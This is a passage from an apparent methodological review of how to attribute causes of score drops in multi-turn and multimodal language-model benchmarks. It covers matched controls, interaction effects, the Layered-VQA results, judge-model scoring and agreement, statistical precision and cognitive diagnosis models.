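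This result also comes from selected failures, and some of the 96 may have been false alarms that would have disappeared in a second check anyway. Most of the study's comparisons used replies that other chatbots had written in the original conversations, so they mainly concern fixed histories. When Huang and colleagues used the models' own replies instead, the answers were often about as good without those replies as with them.

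## Attributing a score drop to one cause

When a model's score falls in longer conversations, it is tempting to say that length caused the drop. The claim should mean that changing the length alone, with everything else held fixed, changes the score:

effect of X = score with X changed − score with X unchanged

"Everything else" covers the question, the evidence, the right answer, the instructions and the marking. ReTurn's matched pairs come close to this.

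### Labels and repairs

Many researchers instead read the wrong answers and sort them by type, but this doesn't show what would have prevented each error. MemLens used seven such labels and attributed most multi-session errors to reasoning, while its evidence-only test pointed to a failure to find the facts.

Testing a label requires repairing the suspected fault and checking whether the answer changes. In the mug conversation, a total of 28 pounds suggests that the model used the old price. The designer can test this by removing the message that gives the old price. If the model then answers 35, that message helped cause the error. If the total is still wrong, the label was wrong or at least incomplete.

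*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a larger scale to debug teams of AI agents. It had GPT-4o read the records of failed web-research tasks and guess which step went wrong. It then edited that step, reran the task from there three times, and counted the guess as confirmed if at least two runs succeeded. Of 234 guesses, 49 were confirmed, 46 were refuted, and 16 brought partial progress. The other 123 stayed undecided, often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction. Several different edits could also each repair the same failure, in which case there is no single faulty step.

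Human labels aren't much more reliable. Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 failures that human annotators had labeled and judged 14 of the labels uncertain, including 7 where they saw no clear error at the labeled step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts independently labeled agent failures and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

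A rerun can also succeed by luck, so testing a repair requires a control. The ReplayRCA method, described in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), compares each changed action with a rerun of the original action. Such tests are still uncommon. Most methods infer the cause of a failure from records alone, according to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026).

Designers can also introduce errors themselves. When a user rejects a suggested flight, the rejection doesn't reveal which of the assistant's earlier interpretations was wrong, and several may be. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, therefore inserted errors into simulated conversations, because they could measure their method's accuracy only if they knew which interpretations were wrong. At the highest error rate, the method ranked a wrong interpretation first in 74.4% of failed conversations,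 compared with 62.8% for the best alternative.

### When two causes interact

Even a perfect experiment may not yield a single cause. Here are imaginary scores for questions about the price of a mug:

| | Price never changes | Price changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 90% | 85% |
| Long history | 80% | 55% |

The score falls by 35 points from the easiest version to the hardest. If the designer lengthens the history first, the score drops 10 points, and changing the price then lowers it by another 25. If the designer changes the price first, the score drops 5 points, and lengthening the history then lowers it by another 30. The drops total 35 points in either order, and nothing in the data makes one order more correct than the other.

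One solution is to average over the two orders, which gives length (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and the price change (25 + 5) / 2 = 15 points. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to economic forecasts, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a change in a model's performance among changes in its data. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of causes, so three causes require eight versions of the test and four require sixteen.

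The shares add up correctly, but they don't predict what a repair would achieve. Shortening the history of the hardest version would recover 30 points, and removing the price change would recover 25. Together that makes 55, more than the whole loss, because 20 of the 35 points disappear with either repair. Those 20 points are the interaction:

interaction = 35 − 10 − 5 = 20

These 20 points are lost only when the history is long and the price also changes, so the loss can't be attributed to either cause alone. Perhaps the model can find a price in a long history when any mention of it gives the right answer, and can pick the newer of two prices when both are nearby, but can't do both at once.

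*Shapley Sets* (2023) warns that equal shares can mislead when causes interact, and proposes crediting the interacting causes as a group. For a benchmark, it is simpler to report all four scores. These show that length alone lowers the score by 10 points, the price change alone lowers it by 5, and the two together lower it by 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction remains here in log-odds, where the separate losses add up to 1.27 but the actual loss is 2.00.

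The designer also needs enough questions, since the interaction combines the sampling errors of four scores. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about 9 to 31 points with 200 different questions in each version, but includes zero with only 50. Using the same questions in all four versions usually narrows the interval.

### Splitting a picture and splitting a question

When a model receives a picture in parts over several turns, a drop in its score could come from difficulty handling the turns or difficulty putting the picture together. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Layered-VQA, to separate the two.

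Each of its 93 scenes has two to six layers, one for the background and one for each object. Every layer is the same size as the original picture, so stacking the layers recreates it exactly. For the mugs, one layer would show the empty shelf and another would show a single red mug alone in its usual place. The researchers wrote 300 questions, which range from naming an object to counting and judging spatial relations. GPT-5.6-Luna split each question into three to six pieces, and people checked the result.

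The benchmark delivers each question in 16 ways. Eleven open models and two commercial ones went through all of them three times, which makes 187,200 conversations. Only the model's last reply counts. These are the main results:

| What the model receives | Open models, average | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question, whole picture | 60.4% | 69.3% | 86.2% |
| Question in pieces, one turn | 56.3% | 69.4% | 85.8% |
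| Question in pieces, several turns | 46.0% | 65.4% | 83.5% |
| Picture in pieces, one turn | 41.7% | 64.2% | 85.0% |
| Picture in pieces, several turns | 31.6% | 62.1% | 83.6% |
| The same, then the whole picture | 65.9% | 68.9% | 86.0% |

For the open models, splitting the question within a single turn lowers scores by 4.1 points, and splitting the picture within a single turn lowers them by 18.7. Spreading the pieces of either over several turns lowers scores by about 10 more. A tester who compared only the whole picture with the turn-by-turn version would see a 28.8-point drop and might attribute it to the conversation, though nearly two-thirds of the drop occurs when all the pieces are given in a single turn.

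Another version repeats all the earlier layers at every turn, so the model has nothing to remember. The open models then score 41.5%, almost the same as when they get all the layers at once. Repeating the layers therefore removes the drop caused by spreading them over several turns, but not the drop caused by splitting the picture. Ending with the whole picture raises the score above its starting point. Ending a split question with the whole question gives a similar gain of about 6 points, so a final reminder seems to help with both pictures and questions.

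The paper's title goes too far in calling conversation cheap. Sai Teja and colleagues base this claim on a drop of only 4.1 points when the question is split within one turn, which measures the effect of rewording. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowers scores by about 10 more points, and the effect varies widely between models. Ministral-3-8B loses another 23 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B gains 4. Splitting the picture within one turn has a more uniform effect, lowering every open model's score by 13 to 22 points.

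The drop is also much smaller for the commercial models. Gemini-3.7-Flash loses 1.2 points when the picture is split into pieces and 2.6 when the pieces arrive over several turns. Each commercial model marked its own answers, while the open models marked theirs by majority vote, and models tend to give their own answers higher scores. But this bias would explain Gemini's small losses only if it raised scores more for split pictures than for whole ones. Split pictures therefore seem to be difficult for particular models rather than inherently difficult.

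Some of the loss may come from the strange format, since models rarely see a lone object on an empty canvas. Sai Teja and colleagues reply that scores fall by only 1.7 points when all the layers are added beside the whole picture. This is weak evidence, because a model that has the whole picture can ignore the layers. Comparing types of question is more convincing. Splitting the picture lowers scores by 12.6 points on questions about one object and by 25.9 points on questions about several, such as those on counts and positions. The strange format could account for much of the 12.6-point drop. The additional 13.3 points (95% interval 7.4 to 18.9) are better evidence that the models have trouble putting the scene together.

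Real effects aren't always additive either. Spreading the question over turns lowers the score by 14.4 points and spreading the picture lowers it by 28.8, but spreading both lowers it by only 24 to 26, depending on how the researchers pair them. The published example of the combined version leaves out a layer that the question doesn't need, which may have made it easier.

Another score drop has been attributed to the wrong cause. Open models score 41.0% when the layers they need come late and 26.5% when these come early. Sai Teja and colleagues attribute this to evidence that arrives before the question, but their own schedule puts the question first in both versions. The early version differs by ending with an irrelevant layer. Because only the last reply counts, a model may have answered correctly and then switched to a wrong answer after seeing that layer. Scoring the reply that follows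 the last useful layer would test this.

### A control can add a difficulty

Layered-VQA also has an "oracle" version, which gives the model only the layers that a person would need to answer. The open models' scores fall by 14.8 points in this version, from 60.4% to 45.5%, even though it resembles an evidence-only control, which should raise scores or leave them unchanged.

Sai Teja and colleagues conclude that perfect retrieval makes models worse. But the oracle version differs from the original in two ways, because it removes the unneeded objects and also breaks up the picture:

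| | All the content | Only what the question needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 60.4% | not tested |
| Separate layers | 41.7% | 45.5% |

Within the bottom row, giving models only the needed layers helps a little. All eleven open models do better than they do with every layer, though both commercial models do slightly worse. The missing version, with the needed layers stacked into one picture, would show whether leaving out the rest of the scene does any harm.

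The same thing can happen in a conversational test. An evidence-only control might drop the message that explains which shelf is in the photo, or crop the photo to the mugs and lose the box that showed their size. A low score on the control is therefore ambiguous, because the cuts may have made the question harder.

### Right answers that came too early

Correct answers can also mislead, because the model may have guessed them. When the layers arrive one at a time, the researchers know when the model first had the evidence, and many correct answers came before then. For example, one question asks what natural landscape rises behind some barns, and the answer, a mountain range, is a fair guess without the picture.

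Sai Teja and colleagues give two different figures for the share of these early answers. The share is more than a third in the main results, where accuracy falls from 42.0% to 27.0% if only answers given after the evidence count. It is "nearly three in ten" in the conclusion, which matches a fall from 40.1% to 28.7% in an appendix. The first figure, about 36%, appears to be right, because the individual scores of the eleven open models average 42.0% and 27.0%. Even Gemini-3.7-Flash's accuracy falls from 83.5% to 63.5%.

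The instructions ask for an answer or a clarifying question at every turn, which encourages models to commit early. A model that guesses right and then confirms its guess when the layer arrives apparently still counts as answering too early, so 36% is not necessarily the share of answers that were pure guesses.

Guessing matters for attribution because correct guesses stay correct under almost any change to the evidence. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 20 of them by guessing, and a longer history then makes it miss the evidence half the time. Its score falls by one-third, from 60 to 40, even though it loses half of the correct answers that depended on the evidence. Asking each question without the picture would measure the guessing rate, but none of the 16 versions includes this test.

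The models also did poorly at identifying where their answers came from. Given the whole picture and all the layers, the open models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly, but they both answered correctly and named exactly the right layers for only 9.0%. The second measure is strict, since naming one extra layer counts as a failure. The layers a model names may also not be the ones it used.

### Failed search and failed synthesis

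When a system searches documents before answering, its score can drop because it found the wrong documents or because it misused the right ones. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad separated these two causes in a text-only experiment. They took 750 questions that each require several facts and delivered them in three ways: whole, as a list of clues in one message, or one clue per turn. Ten models answered them using seven search methods. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the right answer.

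With all of the user's messages so far as the search query, the average score fell by 5.1 points between the whole question and one clue per turn. Two of the search methods lost similar amounts for opposite reasons:

| | Whole question to list | List to one clue per turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | −11.7 | +5.2 | −6.5 |
| HippoRAG, which picks out names and follows links between them | −1.4 | −3.4 | −4.8 |

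BM25 found 45.6% of the necessary passages with the whole question but only 18.6% with the list. Searching again at every turn raised this to 35.3%, which fits the partial recovery in its score. HippoRAG found slightly more of the passages with the clues than with the whole question, so poorer search can't explain its loss, a difference from BM25 that the total score alone would not show.

Handa and Azad also compared pairs of conversations in which the system found every necessary passage both times. The score was 73.7 when the model got the whole question at once and 62.1 when it got one clue per turn, a gap of 11.6 points. Because the model had the passages it needed in both cases, they attribute the gap to poor synthesis.

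These pairs make up only 24.4% of the total and come mostly from the easier questions, so the 11.6 points can't be a share of the overall 5.1. The conversation also adds new passages at every turn, and the model may have lost track of the right ones. A cleaner test would supply the same passages in both versions and change only how the question is presented. However, the scoring credits the best answer given at any point, which favors the conversations because they offer more attempts, so the real gap could be larger.

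### Whether abilities can be tested apart

Some researchers doubt that abilities can be tested separately. In ConvBench, Liu and colleagues argue that these abilities are "highly dependent on each other", so a wrong answer to a separate reasoning question could equally come from bad perception. Each of their conversations therefore builds from perception to reasoning to creation.

Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench*, also start from a hierarchy. Bloom's taxonomy, which comes from education, runs from recall and understanding up to evaluation and creation, with each level building on those below. They don't assume that models follow this order, and the models they tested did well on understanding but poorly on recall. This result may not be evidence against the hierarchy, because each level has its own questions about its own pictures, and the recall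 questions may be harder.

The hierarchy view is right that a raw reasoning score always includes some perception and memory, but a designer may still be able to separate them. If the question states that there are seven mugs, a miscount can't cause the error, however much the model depends on counting in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues use this approach themselves when they replace a model's perception answer with a correct one.

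The contrasts also have a limit, because different repairs can fix the same error. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, measured this with questions about single pictures. To improve perception, they gave the tested model a detailed description of the picture written by a stronger model. To improve reasoning, they had the stronger model answer from the tested model's own description. For Qwen3-VL-2B on the MMBench benchmark, each repair fixed 65% of the errors, and at least one of the two fixed about 80%. This means that about half of all the errors could be fixed either way, so they can't be attributed to perception or reasoning alone.

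The percentages are rough, since the researchers used only 200 questions per benchmark. They also gave improved perception up to four chances to fix each error, compared with two for improved reasoning. But the results vary enough between models to show that a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate what limits a model's score. On MME, better reasoning fixed more of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors (70% versus 55%), while better perception fixed more of Gemma-3-27B's (79% versus 51%). On MathVista, which is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, better perception fixed more errors for all four models.

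A designer can measure how much a model's score on the total price rises when the question states the number of mugs. To say that miscounting causes 60% of the model's errors, the designer would also have to show that no other repair fixes the same errors.

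## Scoring answers and checking that the scores measure separate abilities

Every comparison so far depends on accurate scoring. If a judge model accepts vague answers to memory questions about photos but rejects them for updating questions about prices, the tested model will seem better at memory than at updating, even if the pairs are carefully matched.

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. In 61.2% of them, the ability being measured was a composite of several others, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The paper recommends measuring each component separately and controlling for unrelated skills that a task also requires.

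### Three ways to mark an answer

Exact match is the most common scoring method, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review used it at least in part. It takes little effort to run and is consistent, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. Designers can reduce this problem by adding an instruction such as "answer with a number only", but the question then also tests instruction following. Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately whether the model can follow the format, and allowing retries.

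Multiple-choice answers are trivial to mark, but the options give the model hints. If they include both 28 and 35 pounds, the model can infer that the conversation mentioned two prices, and if they include "the user never said", it can infer that refusing is possible.

A judge model can score free-form answers, but it makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues compared the judge in MemLens, Qwen3-VL-235B, with a program that applies strict rules. The program re-scored 12,234 answers to questions with a fixed form of answer, such as a number, a date or a refusal. It agreed with the judge on 93.6% of them. The judge accepted 5.4% that failed the rules and rejected 1.0% that passed.

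The gap was widest on questions about the order of events, where models scored 27.5% with the judge and 15.0% with the rules. The judge apparently gave credit for nearly correct orders, so the rules seem right here. They may be too strict in other cases. Three systems dropped out of the top ten under the rules, and all three tend to include long explanations with their answers.

Changing the scoring method doesn't reorder the top five, but three of the top ten drop out. That is a fairly large change, though Ren and colleagues conclude that the choice of method doesn't reorder the top of the ranking. If people read the answers on which the judge and the rules disagree, they would learn which method to trust for each kind of question.

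### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can be misleading. The MemLens judge accepted only 6.8% of answers to arithmetic questions, so a second judge that rejected everything would agree with it 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0.

To check their judge, Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini mark a sample of 800 answers again. They report 96.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.93. The sample included 200 answers that had automatically received zero and 15 empty ones, which would have made agreement easy, but the published figures fit the remaining 585. On these, the first judge accepted 43.6% and the second 40.7%. By chance they would agree on 0.436 × 0.407 + 0.564 × 0.593 = 51.2%, so:

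κ = (0.964 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.93

Two judges can make the same mistakes, so agreement with people matters more than agreement between judges. On 484 answers, the MemLens judge agreed with the consensus of three annotators 93.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. In 29 of its 31 errors, the judge accepted a wrong answer. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed beforehand, so it is hard to say how much better a judge could do.

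### When the judge is kinder to one ability

The two judges didn't differ equally on every ability. These are the shares of answers that each accepted:

| | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 45.6% | 39.1% |
| Facts combined from several chats | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Time | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| Updates | 30.3% | 27.6% |
| Refusal | 63.5% | 60.3% |

Switching judges would narrow the gap between scores on single facts and combined facts by 6.5 points, even if every model's answers stayed the same. The sample deliberately includes difficult cases, so the effect on the full benchmark is probably smaller. A shift of this size hardly matters for GPT-5.4, whose scores on these two abilities are 41 points apart, but it could easily create or hide a gap of 5 points.

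Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

measured score = true score + f × (1 − true score)

Suppose a model answers 60% of memory questions and 60% of updating questions correctly. If the judge accepts 10% of the wrong memory answers but none of the wrong updating answers, the model will score 64% on memory and 60% on updating, and will appear to be weaker at updating.

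A lenient judge also makes the drop in accuracy from long histories look smaller, because they produce more wrong answers for it to accept. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers (f = 10%), a true drop from 80% to 40% is measured as a drop from 82% to 46%, or 36 points instead of 40.

The remedy is to have people check a sample of answers for each ability, including many wrong ones, and to report how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. If f, the share of wrong answers accepted, is known, the designer can correct the score: (0.64 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.60. An overall kappa isn't enough, since it can be high even when all the errors fall on one ability. In the MemLens check against people, 11 of the 29 wrongly accepted answers concerned single facts and 5 concerned updates. Another 10 concerned refusal, mostly hedged replies that the judge counted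 as refusals, but 9 of those came from early runs that no longer count towards the results.

### Models that mark their own work

Judges may also favor particular models. In the Layered-VQA study, Sai Teja and colleagues had each of the eleven open models mark the conversations of all eleven, including its own. After adjusting for the quality of each model's answers and each judge's general leniency, they found that every model still favored its own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model. Letting models mark themselves would therefore make the weakest one look much closer to the rest than it is.

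A majority vote of all eleven judges matched human judgments on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Each model has only one of the eleven votes on its own answers, which limits the effect of any bias toward them. But several judges belong to the Qwen family, and voting doesn't cancel out biases they share.

Ren and colleagues had a similar worry because their judge, a Qwen model, is also one of the models being tested. It was more lenient than GPT-5.4-mini by 3.0 points for Qwen models and 2.7 points for the others, so there is little sign that it favors its own family.

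### How much the questions really tell

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods can still understate uncertainty if they treat every question as independent. Four questions about one conversation share the same photo and filler, so a model may get several wrong together if the photo is blurry.

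Let m be the number of questions per conversation and ρ the correlation between results within a conversation. The variance of the average score then grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With four questions per conversation and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. A benchmark with 800 questions about 200 conversations then estimates the overall score as precisely as 500 independent questions would. Near a score of 50%, the 95% interval widens from ±3.5 to ±4.4 percentage points. If ρ were 1, the 800 questions would give only as much precision as 200 independent ones.

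This applies to the average over all four questions. The memory score is unaffected if each conversation has only one question per ability. Sharing conversations also makes the estimated difference between two abilities more precise, because an unusually hard conversation lowers both scores. With ρ = 0.2, the variance of that difference is 20% lower than with separate conversations.

Layered-VQA has 300 questions about only 93 scenes. For their main comparisons, Sai Teja and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap that draws whole scenes at random, with all their questions, and recalculates the result each time. The "±" figures in their main results show how much scores varied over three runs on the same scenes, so they don't measure how the models would do on new ones.

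A benchmark can also look much larger than the part that matters. MemLens has 789 questions, but its update scores rest on 116. Near 50%, the 95% interval is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 116) = 0.091

The interval is about 9 points either way, so GPT-5.4's update score of 47.4% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 38% to 57%. That range includes the 50.9% scored by Kimi-K2.5, the best model on updates. The memory systems answered only 29 update questions, so their intervals are about 18 points either way.

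### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. Here are imaginary results for 116 update questions:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 40 | 20 |
| Model A wrong | 6 | 50 |

Model A answers 60 of 116 questions correctly and model B answers 46, a difference of 12 percentage points. If the models had answered different questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 25 points, so the difference could be chance. But they answered the same questions, and on 90 of them both were right or both were wrong, so those 90 don't favor either model. Of the other 26, only A was right on 20 and only B on 6. If either model were equally likely to be the correct one, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.9% of the time (McNemar's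 test). The 95% interval that accounts for this pairing runs from about 4 to 20 points.

The same approach works for one model under two conditions, such as a short and a long history.

If a designer runs this test for four abilities at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.25% here, and the result above would still meet that threshold.

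Ren and colleagues applied this correction to 72 cases in MemLens where a system's score on some ability rose when the history got longer, though the evidence stayed the same. The threshold for 72 tests is 0.07%, and none of the rises met it. The strongest rise among the vision-language models had a p-value of 2.2%, with nine questions going from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This rise occurred largely because, on eight of those nine questions, the model had hit its output limit with the shorter history and never finished its answer.

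The corrected threshold of 0.07% will also miss many real differences, so it is better to choose a few comparisons before seeing the results.

### What correlations across models can show

If two sets of questions depend on the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists check that a test correlates with tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) and correlates less with tests of different ones (discriminant validity).

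Ren and colleagues did this for MemLens with Spearman correlations, which compare how two sets of scores rank the same systems. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They found that scores on single facts and updates go together most closely, while scores on combining facts from several chats are only weakly related to single facts and refusal. The published scores of the 27 vision-language models in the shortest histories give these values:

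| | Updates | Several chats | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Updates | – | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Several chats | – | – | 0.19 |

The first result makes sense because both kinds of question require the model to find and read a particular picture. But Ren and colleagues also call the five abilities "largely independent", which doesn't fit values of 0.76 and 0.61 very well.

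The correlations are also imprecise. With 27 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the models are independent and 15 of them come from two Qwen families.

Two scores can correlate highly without measuring the same ability, because some models are better at everything. If memory and updating each correlate 0.8 with a model's overall quality, they will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes this problem in results from a large public leaderboard. Standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, mostly found a proxy for model size. The thesis instead uses size to predict the abilities and the abilities to predict the scores, allowing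 for measurement error. This is difficult with commercial models, whose sizes are usually secret, but a designer can still check whether a correlation also holds among models of similar overall quality.

A model's answering habits can have the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer about 55% of both the single-fact and the update questions in MemLens. This lowers both scores, largely regardless of whether the two kinds of question draw on the same ability.

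Low correlations can mislead too. A score that is mostly noise won't correlate with anything, so it will look like a separate ability. What matters is reliability, meaning how well a set of questions would reproduce its ranking of models if similar questions replaced them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

In MemLens, scores on the two kinds of single-fact question correlate 0.87, which implies a reliability of about 0.93 for their combined score. Scores on the three kinds of question about several chats (sums, counts and matching identities) correlate only 0.20 on average, which implies a reliability of about 0.43 for their combined score. With these reliabilities, the two combined scores would correlate only √(0.93 × 0.43) = 0.63 even if they measured the same ability. They actually correlate 0.25, which corresponds to a true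 correlation of about 0.25 / 0.63 = 0.4 between the two abilities.

The 0.20 correlation may also be low because adding prices, counting cats and recognizing a plant are different abilities, in which case the benchmark has no single "reasoning" score to correlate with anything. Either way, the low correlation is weak evidence that reasoning is separate from memory. Repairs tested on a single model, such as stating the number of mugs in the question, are better evidence because they don't depend on which models are in the sample.

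### Working back from answers to skills

Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, start with a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each question requires. The earlier table of requirements for the mug questions is an example. A program then looks for the set of skills that best explains each test taker's right and wrong answers.

The simplest version is called DINA, and Le, Nissen and colleagues (2025), in *Applying cognitive diagnostic models to mechanics concept inventories*, used it on the physics tests of 19,889 students. It assumes that a test taker either has a skill or doesn't, and that a question requires all of its listed skills. Being excellent at arithmetic can't make up for missing the new price. Two parameters allow for accidents. The slip parameter s is the chance of a wrong answer despite having every required skill, and the guess parameter g is the chance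 of a right answer without them:

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here η is 1 if the test taker has all the required skills and 0 otherwise. With s = 10% and g = 5%, the mug questions would come out like this:

| | Red mugs | Price now | Total price now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has every skill | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Lacks only reasoning | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Lacks only updating | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Can't read photos | 5% | 90% | 5% |
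| Lacks only memory | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Lacks everything | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The total price alone can't distinguish the last five models. The three questions together distinguish most of them, but not the last two, because all three require memory. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four skills, 10 produce the results in the bottom row.

Statistical methods can't fix this, so the designer has to add questions that each require only one skill. Three of these are controls from earlier sections. The photo alone tests reading, the two price messages without filler test updating, and "What is seven times five?" tests reasoning. The fourth asks what a mug cost at first, which requires only memory. With these four questions added, each of the 16 possible combinations of skills produces a different pattern of answers.

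The guess parameter, g, also shows why a right answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence of skill. A right answer is 18 times as likely from a model with the skills as from one without them when g is 5%, but only 1.8 times as likely when g is 50%, the chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly.

The rule that a correct answer requires every skill fails when the text reveals what the photo shows. Treating each skill as either present or absent is also crude, since a model may find the right price four times out of five.

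### Two applications from 2026

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 questions from five text benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each question requires, and a clustering program merged 13,276 different descriptions into 100 skills. The method then gives each model a level between 0 and 1 for each skill, instead of a yes or no.

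SkillEval's skill estimates were very stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between training runs from different random starts. IRTNet, a rival method without a skill table, reached at most 0.43, even with its results aligned as well as possible. Some of SkillEval's stability comes from its design, since every run used the same skill table. A harder test would be to build a new table with a different language model and compare the results.

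Three annotators also checked 780 skill-question pairs, judging only whether the question required the listed skill. A majority accepted 83.6% of the pairs, and the average kappa between annotators was 0.72. This check would not have detected required skills that GPT-4o-mini had left out.

Arda and colleagues report an AUC of 72% on questions the system hadn't seen. AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. IRTNet reached 75%, but its hidden dimensions change from run to run and have no clear meaning. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a method has identified the right abilities.

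*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study, with 41 models and 35 mathematical abilities. Its AUC for unseen questions was 80–89% within a benchmark and 77–86% across benchmarks. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the estimates correlated above 0.7 with accuracy on the relevant questions in at least two of three benchmarks. This check seems partly circular, because the estimates come from answers to the same questions. The weak results were mostly for abilities with fewer than ten questions.

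Both systems use single-turn text questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work for conversations with images. Multi-turn benchmarks are also typically run on a few dozen models at most, rather than thousands.

The larger weakness is that the skill table is itself a judgement. A language model wrote most of the table in *Beyond Scores*, and experts spot-checked 10% of it. One response is to use the models' answers to correct the table. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) groups questions by the similarity of their text, then revises the groups to fit the models' answers. Le and colleagues' program also suggested changes, but physics experts decided whether to make them.

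Neither approach guarantees that a skill's name matches what is being measured. For example, the table might list "What does a mug cost now?" as requiring updating when every model just repeats the last price mentioned. The program would then label this habit "updating", and the numbers might fit perfectly. A control, such as a later change in the price of a bowl, would reveal the mistake.
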